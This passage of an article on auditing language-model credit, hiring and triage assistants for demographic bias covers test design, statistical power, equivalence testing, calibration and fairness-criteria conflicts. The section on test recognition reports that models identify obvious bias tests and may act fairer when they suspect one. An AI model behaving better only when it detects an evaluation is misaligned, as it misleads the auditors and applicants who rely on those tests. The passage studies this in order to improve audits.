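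In September 2026 Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field they took 12 invented files from the public benchmark introduced in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026). They paired each file with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated each version, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applicants in sets of four.

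Before collecting the data, Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None of the 36 differences was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The table gives some of the results for Black applicants compared with white applicants, with positive numbers favouring Black applicants:

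| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, lending | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Rating, hiring | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Rating, triage | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Decision, hiring | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking, hiring | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The ratings in lending and hiring slightly favored Black applicants, by about half as much as in Lukk's experiment. The ranking penalty did not appear. The lending models approved 56% of applications overall, with no significant difference between groups.

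The two ranking tasks differed slightly because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and earlier audits did not. Without ties, a model must rank four identical applications arbitrarily, and its ranking may depend on the names or the order of the list. The ban on ties could explain part of Lukk's reversal.

### When the model recognises a test

Four identical loan files with four different names look like a test of discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of possible answers and once without. The table gives the share of ranking requests that the models called a fairness or bias test:

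| Applications in the ranking | With a list of answers | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical files, different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical files, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different files, different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different files, same racial group | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial comparison, so its 74% is a false-alarm rate. Listing "fairness test" as a possible answer evidently prompts models to choose it. The answers models give in their own words are a better measure, and in those they nearly always identified the obvious tests but almost never the disguised ones.

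A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would with real applicants. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 between claimants. When the requests were identical apart from names signalling race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also differed in content, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk argues that tests with identical applications understate the disparities that models produce elsewhere.

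This evidence is weaker than it looks. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of otherwise identical files, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby, so the ties aren't evidence of special caution about race. Lukk's models split the money unequally when otherwise identical requests gave different causes of need, but the cause of need is arguably a good reason to treat people differently. Some of the $121 may also be noise, because Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap. That average would be above zero even if the gaps were random and favoured each group equally often.

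Most credit assistants see one application at a time, which makes it harder for them to detect that two versions are being compared. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked about single applications without offering a list of answers, none of the models' replies described a fairness test. A matched-pair test that submits each version separately therefore has a good chance of going unrecognised, at least when only the name signals the applicant's demographic group.

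### Order, wording and context

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of different files, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings (0.049), though the data aren't sufficient to establish that it is truly larger. If a tester always listed the white applicant first, the order alone could produce a bigger gap than the 0.067 positions in Lukk's experiment. Testers can avoid this by putting each group in each position equally often, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

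In this part of the study, Black and white names were given different applications, which made one new wording of the hiring-rating instructions seem at first to create a large bias. Under that wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names averaged 3.43. Under the original wording, the same two sets of applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39.

The cause was a mistake in how they assigned names to applications. Suppose a tester has four applications and a list of names that alternates between Black and white. Assigning the names in rotation gives applications 1 and 3 only Black names and applications 2 and 4 only white ones, however long the list is. If applications 2 and 4 are stronger, the model will appear to favour white applicants. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial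 gap fell to between −0.02 and −0.01 points. A new run with the names assigned evenly gave similar results. Testers should check that every group received the same applications, particularly when they run only part of the full design.

Adding background information may matter more than rephrasing an instruction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested hiring decisions by Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. When the prompt included details about a real company, all three models developed racial gaps of 6–9% in their yes-or-no answers. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning and returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts and turned reasoning off wherever they could. A lender should test the full prompt its assistant will use, including any lending policy and any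 instruction about how many applications to approve.

### Turning a table into text

Most credit records are tables, and a lender has to convert them into text for a language model. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the US, using ten open models. One format lists each column with its value, such as "sex: female". Another, called LIFT, uses a sentence that starts "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The facts are the same, but the sentence makes the applicant's sex more prominent.

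Sentence-like formats sometimes improved predictions of loan outcomes but tended to widen the gap in approval rates between men and women whom the data record as good borrowers. Adding example loans to the prompt also improved predictions, but with eight examples, some formats produced gaps of more than 10 percentage points in the Ghanaian data.

The samples were too small to measure these gaps well. Azime and colleagues tested the models on a fifth of each data set, about 120 to 290 applicants. With the column-by-column format, the largest gaps among good borrowers were 16 points in the German data and 17 points in the US data. Random guessing, which ignores sex, produced gaps of 38 and 35 points in the same data.

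LLaMA-3-8B had no gap in any of the three countries. But some of the models that looked fair were useless because they approved or denied nearly everyone, which always produces a gap close to zero. With the column-by-column format, none of the ten models predicted outcomes better than a basic logistic regression. The study gives decent evidence that the format affects a model's answers, but little evidence of how much it affects fairness. A matched-pair test in each format would measure that effect more precisely.

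### Temperature and repeated runs

Setting a model's temperature to zero reduces noise, but it can create or hide a gap if the lender uses a different setting. Suppose an assistant at the lender's setting approves a file 52% of the time with a white name and 48% of the time with a Black name. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, so it always approves the file with the white name and always denies it with the Black name. If the rates are 95% and 75%, it always approves the file with either name, and the 20-point gap disappears.

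The noise that remains at temperature zero depends on the model and on where it runs. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical decisions, reran unchanged cases on several models. At the default settings, two runs of the same case disagreed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. At temperature zero, three of the four models run locally always gave the same answer to the same case, but repeated runs on a model reached over the internet still disagreed 2.3% of the time. How a provider groups requests and does its arithmetic can change the result slightly.

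This random variation makes the share of changed decisions a poor measure of bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive a formula for a yes-or-no decision on a single file:

disagreement between versions = average disagreement between reruns + (difference in approval probability)²

Suppose the assistant approves the white version of an application 50% of the time and the Black version 40%. Two runs of the white version give different decisions 50% of the time, and two runs of the Black version do so 48% of the time, for an average of 49%. One run of each version gives different decisions 50% of the time, so a serious ten-point gap in approval rates adds only one point to the share of changed decisions. The tester should look at the direction of the changes instead, because the net change equals the difference in approval rates, which is the full ten points.

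Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in one model. However, the tester is then evaluating a majority-vote system, which a lender that makes one request per applicant doesn't have.

A related error can occur when a test covers more than two groups. Morla and colleagues originally compared the spread of a model's scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. If random variation has a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs differ by 4.5 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six runs differ by 10.1. The ratio is 2.25 even when group membership has no effect, so random variation accounted for nearly all of the apparent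 disparity. The right comparison is with the spread of six identical runs.

### Detection floors and sample sizes

For a standard test at the 5% level, the detection floor at 80% power is:

detection floor = 2.8 × standard error

The smallest difference a test can be expected to detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times its standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to pass it that often. The hiring decisions in Vohra and Ravikiran's study had a standard error of 0.167 percentage points, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.47 percentage points, which is very good. For the lending ratings, the smallest detectable difference is 0.042 points on the five-point scale.

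The lending rankings were much less precise. Their standard error was 0.047 positions, so the floor was 0.13, about twice the 0.067 penalty Lukk reported. If lending had a penalty of that size, the test would have had only about a 30% chance of finding it. Vohra and Ravikiran give no floor for lending approvals, which is probably the figure a lender would want most.

A tester can turn the calculation around to find the number of applications needed. For two separate groups of applicants with approval rates p₁ and p₂:

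number in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap²

For matched pairs:

number of pairs = 7.85 × (share of pairs whose decision changes) / gap²

The 7.85 is 2.8 squared, before rounding. The share of changed decisions has to come from a trial run or a similar study. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, changing the name on a résumé changed 5.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's decisions and 15.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's. With those figures, and a reference approval rate of 80% for the separate groups, the tester needs:

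| Design | To detect a 3-point gap | To detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 2,900 in each group | 26,000 in each group |
| Matched pairs, 5.8% of decisions change | 500 pairs | 4,600 pairs |
| Matched pairs, 15.2% of decisions change | 1,300 pairs | 12,000 pairs |

Detecting a gap one third as large takes about nine times as many applications. Few lenders have 26,000 recent applicants from a minority group, but almost any can afford to run 4,600 pairs through a language model.

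These calculations assume that each pair comes from a different base application. Vohra and Ravikiran made 480 versions of the lending files from only 12 originals. Dropping any one original changed their main results by no more than 0.02, but 12 invented files can't represent all the applications a lender receives.

### Testing whether a gap is small enough

An equivalence test can provide evidence that a gap is small. The tester chooses a margin in advance, calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

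Suppose a lender decides that an approval gap of less than 2 percentage points in either direction is acceptable. Three tests could give these results:

| Test | Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant gap? | Shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 | No | No |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

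Tests A and B found the same gap, and neither result is statistically significant, but only A gives good evidence that the gap is acceptably small. In test C, the gap is almost certainly real but smaller than the acceptable margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran used the effects from Lukk's experiment as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. Their hiring ratings passed narrowly, with an interval reaching 0.084. The hiring rankings failed at first. After seeing the initial estimate, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more ranked applications, and the combined interval reached only 0.052. The lending ratings resemble test C, since their interval excludes zero but stays below 0.090.

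The lending rankings could not have passed the equivalence test, whatever the estimate. Passing requires the 90% interval to fit between −0.067 and +0.067, but with a standard error of 0.047 the interval extends 0.077 positions on each side of the estimate. The lending ranking test therefore neither found an effect of the published size nor ruled one out.

An audit can also measure one outcome precisely and another imprecisely. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found that every difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. But in its first study, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids. A credit audit could easily have the same problem if it measured scores precisely but not approvals.

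A test's result depends on the margin as much as on the data. Lukk's effect sizes are suitable margins for checking whether Lukk's finding holds elsewhere, but they don't measure harm to borrowers. Before seeing the results, a lender should choose a margin that it could defend to a rejected applicant.

### Correcting for many comparisons

With 36 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides 5% by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because its threshold rises with the rank of the p-value.

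Suppose an audit runs five tests:

| p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Below it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.027 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without a correction, four results are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three, and Bonferroni, which requires every p-value to be below 0.01, keeps one.

The estimate and interval for Vohra and Ravikiran's lending ratings imply a p-value of about 0.002, which would be strong evidence if this had been the only test. With the correction for 36 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0014 to count as significant, unless others are nearly as small. This result therefore isn't significant, but that is a poor reason to conclude that the effect is zero. The hiring ratings differ in the same direction by almost the same amount, so a slight preference for Black names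 may well be real, though it would be less than a twentieth of a rating point.

The tester also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. In *AgentFairBench*, four hiring results were significant under the grouping that Morla and colleagues finally chose. Six would have been significant under their original plan, and three under a stricter correction. A tester who chooses the grouping after seeing the results can influence the verdict, so the audit plan should specify the grouping in advance.

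### Planting a disparity

Before trusting a finding of no bias, the tester can add a known disparity and check that the test finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates are close to the planted values, but only the two larger disparities are clearly distinguishable from zero. So the test works, but this check doesn't establish that it could find effects as small as Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran rely more on the equivalence tests to establish that. They also planted no disparities in the lending files.

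A tester also needs to know whether the model can tell a good application from a bad one. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some résumé-screening models seemed unbiased only because they couldn't judge whether a candidate suited the job. Morla and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in lending. Claude Haiku approved 94% of the files they designed to be borderline and 36% of those they designed to be clear denials. These high approval rates left little room for a gap between groups. Llama 3.1 8B approved 56% of the borderline files and 12% of the clear denials, so the lack of a consistent group difference in its lending results is more informative.

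A good control for a credit assistant is to raise the debt-to-income ratio sharply in some of the files. If the approval rate for those files doesn't fall, the assistant isn't assessing credit properly, and equal approval rates across groups are very weak evidence that it is fair.

### Why audits disagree about the direction of bias

Models have changed since the early audits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* ran the same hiring test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one from 2023, selected applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

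Changes in how companies train models to behave probably explain much of this shift, though a single model is weak evidence about models from 2023. Release date can't explain everything. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names in the hiring audit, yet in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit it denied more applications when the home was in a minority neighbourhood. Several of the 2024 models in the earlier matched-pair lending tests also treated Black applicants worse.

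Vohra and Ravikiran's tests signalled race differently from those lending tests. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was far smaller when the applicant's name signalled race than when the prompt stated it. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, so we should expect their design to produce a much smaller gap even if the models had not improved.

They also didn't ask for interest rates, where the earlier tests found gaps even in models that approved both groups equally. Morla and colleagues asked Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B for a price tier from 1 to 5 and found no consistent differences between groups in lending. For Haiku, they estimate that their main lending test had a 92% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 48% chance of detecting a moderate one.

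Some of the earlier findings may have reflected general sensitivity to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues reanalysed a set of 70 decision scenarios using two Llama 3.1 models. Stating that the person was Black instead of white made the larger model noticeably more likely to say yes. However, none of the 14 demographic changes they tested altered the answers significantly more than a paraphrase of similar length. Their tests measured the size of the changes but not their direction, so a consistent preference could still exist. Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions well, because they moved too consistently against Black applicants.

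Other recent audits have also found little or no bias. The pain-management audit found no significant difference in any of the 1,386 comparisons in its second study. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring systems, describes a résumé audit with 30,384 evaluations that found effects of race and sex close to zero, apart from small effects for some models and contexts. These results make it less likely that Vohra and Ravikiran's finding is a fluke, but neither audit involved lending.

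Weaker signals of race and newer models probably explain most of the difference between the early lending results and the recent null result. The lending studies changed both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The most useful experiment would be to rerun the 2024 mortgage prompts on a current model, once with race stated and once with names, and to ask for an interest rate as well as a decision.

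## Checking scores against repayment

An assistant can treat matched applications identically and still misjudge the risk of a whole group. To detect this, the tester has to compare the assistant's scores with repayment records. Lenders have these records only for the applicants they approved, but the tests are easier to explain if we assume the records cover every applicant.

### Turning an answer into a probability

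Most of these tests need a probability of default, and a language model's raw output rarely is one. The logit margin M converts into the probability that the model will answer "approve", so a model that is 60% likely to approve an applicant isn't predicting a 40% chance of default.

If the lender can't see the logits, the tester can ask the model to state the risk as a percentage. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses stated confidence because deployed systems often don't reveal token probabilities, but any model that returns text can state its confidence.

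Either kind of score needs adjusting against past loans with known outcomes. A common method is Platt scaling, which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives as:

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(A × s + B))

Here s is the raw score. The tester chooses A and B to fit one set of loans, then checks the result on another. Suppose s is the margin M, and fitting to past loans gives A = 0.8 and B = 1.5. The estimated chance of default is then 14% for an applicant with M = 0.4 and 4% for one with M = 2.

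Platt scaling assumes that risk follows a logistic curve as the score changes. Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score gets worse, and fits a series of steps. It is more flexible, but with few loans, some of the steps may reflect only chance variation.

Neither method turns a poor ranking into a good one. Platt scaling leaves the order of applicants, and therefore the AUC, unchanged as long as the fitted curve rises with the score, which it did for all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*.

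Testers often use the expected calibration error to measure how far the probabilities are off. They sort the predictions into bands, usually ten, and find the gap between the predicted and observed rates in each band. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that isotonic regression cut one model's error from 0.32 to 0.04 on one data set, but only from 0.29 to 0.16 on another. Those tests concerned models' confidence in their own performance, so a lender would have to measure the improvement on its own loans.

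### Calibration within each group

A score can be well calibrated overall but wrong for a particular group. Suppose a lender has these results:

| Predicted risk | Group A: defaults | Group B: defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 14 of 400 (3.5%) |
| 10% | 63 of 600 (10.5%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| 20% | 42 of 200 (21.0%) | 28 of 200 (14.0%) |

To test one group's calibration, the tester compares the number of defaults with the number that the scores predict:

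z = (observed defaults − Σp) / √Σp(1 − p)

For each group, the tester computes z = (defaults − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p)), where p is each borrower's predicted risk and the sums run over the borrowers in the group. In group A, the scores predict 150 defaults and 155 occur, so z = 0.4. In group B, they predict 100 and only 68 occur, so z = −3.4. A lender that sets interest rates by these scores would overcharge group B. If the tester pooled the two groups, z would be −1.8, and the tester would miss the problem.

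The tester should also look at each row, because the totals can match even when the scores overstate risk for a group's safest borrowers and understate it for the riskiest.

The tester can check whether borrowers with the same score default at the same rate in both groups, even when the score only ranks people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines calibration this way. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter definition that also requires the default rate to equal the score.

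Calibration alone is a weak test. If 20% of group B defaults, an assistant that gives every member a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated for the group, even though it rates the group's safest applicants as average risks.

Some evidence suggests that language models can be miscalibrated by race, though it comes from predicting income rather than repayment. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) had models estimate the chance that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people lower scores than white or Asian people who were equally likely to earn that much. These were the two worst models, and the others showed no such striking differences.

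### Error rates for good payers and defaulters

Once the lender sets a threshold, each score becomes a prediction that the applicant will repay or default. Suppose an assistant flags likely defaulters in two groups of 1,000 applicants, with default rates of 10% and 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Defaulters missed | 40 | 80 |
| Good payers flagged | 60 | 120 |
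| Good payers not flagged | 840 | 680 |

Three rates summarize these results:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good payers whom the assistant flags. It is 60/900 = 6.7% in group A and 120/800 = 15% in group B.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the assistant misses, which is 40% in both groups.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged applicants who default, which is 50% in both groups.

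Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equal opportunity requires only that good payers in each group have the same approval rate. Here the lender approves 93.3% of good payers in group A and 85% in group B, so the assistant fails both criteria. It does satisfy predictive parity, which requires both groups to have the same positive predictive value.

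Some data sets code repayment as the "positive" outcome and others code default. Software that computes equal opportunity from the "positives" will compare borrowers who repaid in the first case and those who defaulted in the second.

To test for equal opportunity, the tester can apply the two-proportion test to the good payers alone. For 60 of 900 against 120 of 800, z is 5.6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The same test on the defaulters compares the two FNRs but is much weaker because there are fewer of them. With 100 defaulters in one group and 200 in the other, the detection floor for a gap in FNR is about 17 percentage points.

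### Language models on public credit data

Published error rates for language models mostly come from a few public data sets and are hard to interpret. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to classify applicants in the German data as good or bad credit risks. The gaps between men and women in overall approval and in equal opportunity were both near zero. These small gaps are no reason to think that GPT-3.5 was fair, because it called almost everyone a good risk and its accuracy was near 50%. When the same model predicted who earned more than $50,000, it correctly identified high earners 48 percentage points less often among women than among men.

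*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports that, on a public credit data set, a language model given no examples had an equal-opportunity gap between the sexes of 19.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for the conventional baseline. The language model was also less accurate, at 77.9% against 81.3%. Its gap in overall rates was 8.7 points, so a tester who compared only overall rates would have seen a gap less than half as large.

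For the German data's 310 women and 690 men, these are the approximate detection floors for a gap between the sexes, assuming that the assistant wrongly flags about 20% of good payers and misses about 40% of defaulters:

| Error | All 1,000 loans | A fifth of the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers flagged | 9 points | 21 points |
| Defaulters missed | 16 points | 37 points |

Azime and colleagues measured a 16-point gap among good borrowers in these data, but they used only a fifth of the loans, and the gap is below the 21-point floor for a sample of that size. A tester who gives the language model no examples can use all 1,000 loans, because none have to be held back for training. The larger sample lowers the floor, but the test could still miss a gap that would matter to a lender with a million customers.

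### Why the criteria conflict

The assistant in the example had equal PPVs and equal FNRs, but it wrongly flagged good payers in group B more than twice as often. Better programming can't remove this difference without changing the PPVs, the FNRs or the default rates.

To see why, let p be a group's default rate:

1. The assistant catches a share 1 − FNR of the defaulters, so flagged defaulters make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group.
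2. A share PPV of everyone flagged are defaulters. For each flagged defaulter there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged good payers.
3. Good payers make up 1 − p of the group, so dividing the flagged good payers by 1 − p gives the FPR.

Putting these together gives the formula that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With PPV = 0.5 and FNR = 0.4, the product of the last two factors is 0.6. The first factor is 1/9 when p is 10% and 1/4 when p is 20%, so the FPRs are 6.7% and 15%. If the two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs have to differ.

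If the lender lowered group B's FPR to 6.7%, the group's PPV or FNR would also have to change. If the FNR stays at 40%, the PPV has to rise to 69%, so flagged applicants would have a 69% risk of default in group B and a 50% risk in the other group. If the PPV stays at 50%, the FNR has to rise to 73%, so the assistant would miss nearly three quarters of group B's defaulters.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. The developer replied that defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in these data reoffended, and with that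 difference a program with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without a threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for good payers in both groups. Let a be the average score of defaulters and b the average score of good payers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its default rate, so:

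p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which gives b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

If defaulters in both groups average a score of 40%, good payers average 6.7% in a group with a 10% default rate and 15% in a group with a 20% default rate. Both averages can match across the groups only if the groups have the same default rate or prediction is perfect, with defaulters averaging 100% and good payers 0%.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that passing any finite list of such criteria can't certify fairness. If the two groups' data differ at all, they will violate some criterion not on the list, even when default rates are equal. But the proof counts every difference in the data as a violation, including differences no borrower would have reason to care about. The result is a good argument against calling an assistant "certified fair", but a weaker one against checking the criteria that matter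 most.

The theorems don't determine which criterion a lender should give up. Calibration seems most important when the lender sets interest rates by score, because an error in the score leads directly to a wrong rate. For approvals, the FPR measures how often applicants who would have repaid are refused a loan, which they have good reason to resent.

### Approximate and selective fairness

These results rule out only exact equality, which few lenders need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that people who build such models are usually satisfied with small differences. They found many models that keep the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value close between groups, even when the groups' underlying rates differ moderately.

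If group A in the earlier example keeps its PPV of 50% and FNR of 40%, and group B has a PPV of 55% and an FNR of 45%, then group B's FPR is 11.3%, compared with 6.7% for group A. The groups differ by no more than five percentage points on each of the three rates, even though group B defaults twice as often. Whether that is close enough is debatable, since good payers in group B are still 1.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

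Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that their three conditions can hold approximately only if the default rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. This doesn't contradict the example, because the tolerance determines how near they have to be. A five-point tolerance allows much larger departures from equal default rates or perfect predictions than a half-point tolerance does.

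Another way round the conflict is to let the assistant decide only some of the cases. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, show that a system can equalize PPV, FPR, FNR and the matching rate for unflagged applicants if it may pass some people to another process. Suppose a calibrated assistant gives every applicant a risk of either 5% or 30%:

| | Group A | Group B |
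|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 5% | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants at 30% | 200 | 600 |
| Default rate | 10% | 20% |

The lender sends 400 of group A's low-risk applicants and 400 of group B's high-risk applicants to a loan officer. This leaves each group with 400 applicants at 5% risk and 200 at 30%, so any rule that ignores group membership has the same expected error rates for both groups.

The assistant has to pass 40% of the cases to the loan officer, and those from group A are all low-risk while those from group B are all high-risk. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict returns when we count the officer's decisions too. The assistant also has to use each applicant's group to decide which cases to pass on, and a US lender would struggle to justify that.

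### Why default rates among borrowers mislead

A simpler test is to compare the groups' default rates among people who got loans. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of outcome test in the 1950s. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, it approves only that group's safest applicants, and they should default less often than other borrowers.

Default rates can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same standard to both. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Among 100 borrowers in group A, 80 have a 2% risk and 20 have a 9% risk, so the default rate is 3.4%. Among 100 borrowers in group B, 40 have a 2% risk and 60 have a 9% risk, so the default rate is 6.2%. In an outcome test, the lender would appear more lenient with group B, although it used the same cut-off for everyone.

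Economists call this problem inframarginality. A stricter standard affects applicants at the margin, close to the cut-off, while the default rate averages over all borrowers, most of whom are well inside it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found that inframarginality gave misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops. Comparing PPVs has the same weakness, because flagged applicants in one group may be further past the threshold than those in another. A calibration test avoids it by comparing people with the same score.

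Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a test that needs only approval and repayment rates. It indicates discrimination against a group when the lender approves applicants from that group less often than others and the group's borrowers repay more often. If a lender approves 60% of group A and 48% of group B, and 94% of A's borrowers and 97% of B's repay, the test indicates that B faced a stricter standard. If only 91% of B's borrowers repay, the test is inconclusive.

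Only a stricter cut-off for group B explains why it has fewer approvals and better repayment. With a single cut-off, the group with safer applicants should have both more approvals and better repayment. A more lenient cut-off for B would raise its approvals and lower its repayment rate.

This argument assumes that the share of applicants who belong to group B rises steadily or falls steadily from the riskiest applicants to the safest. The assumption can fail when the lender's information separates good and bad risks much better in one group than in the other. In one example from Gaebler and Goel, a lender uses the same cut-off for both groups and approves 50% of one and 38% of the other. Their repayment rates are 62% and 67% respectively, so the test would wrongly indicate discrimination.

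Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on data from an online lender, law schools, courts and the police, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those data, their test was nearly always right when it gave an answer, while the ordinary outcome test often identified the wrong group as the one the lender favoured. The assumption is worth checking again for a language model that reads free text, since applicants' letters may reveal more about risk in some groups than in others. Gaebler and Goel's test doesn't measure the size of the disparity, and it detects discrimination less often when the groups' risks differ a lot.

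### Profits, and an audit of 79,251 loans

A lender that charges riskier borrowers more can earn the same return from groups with different default rates. Suppose it lends $1,000 for a year to each of 100 people at 20% interest, and 10 of them repay nothing. It gets back 90 × $1,200 = $108,000, a return of 8%. If 12 of 100 people in another group repay nothing, the lender has to charge that group 22.7% to earn the same 8%. If it charges them only 20%, it earns 5.6% and has underpriced the group's risk. If it earns a higher return from one group than from others, it has probably overcharged that group.

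Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. The platform approved and priced the loans automatically, and the researchers had every variable its risk model used. They inferred race and sex mainly from names. For each group, they added up the monthly payments and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the payments are worth what the platform lent.

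| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

The platform earned less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to other racial groups, and less on loans to men than to women. Women paid almost the same interest rates as men but defaulted less often. Black borrowers and men therefore got favourable prices relative to their actual risk, while women got unfavourable ones.

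Coots and colleagues found evidence against two innocent explanations for the gaps in returns. The first was that the platform accepts lower returns on safer loans, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest. The second was that these borrowers are better at shopping around and accept only the cheapest offers. The auditors estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and found the same gaps.

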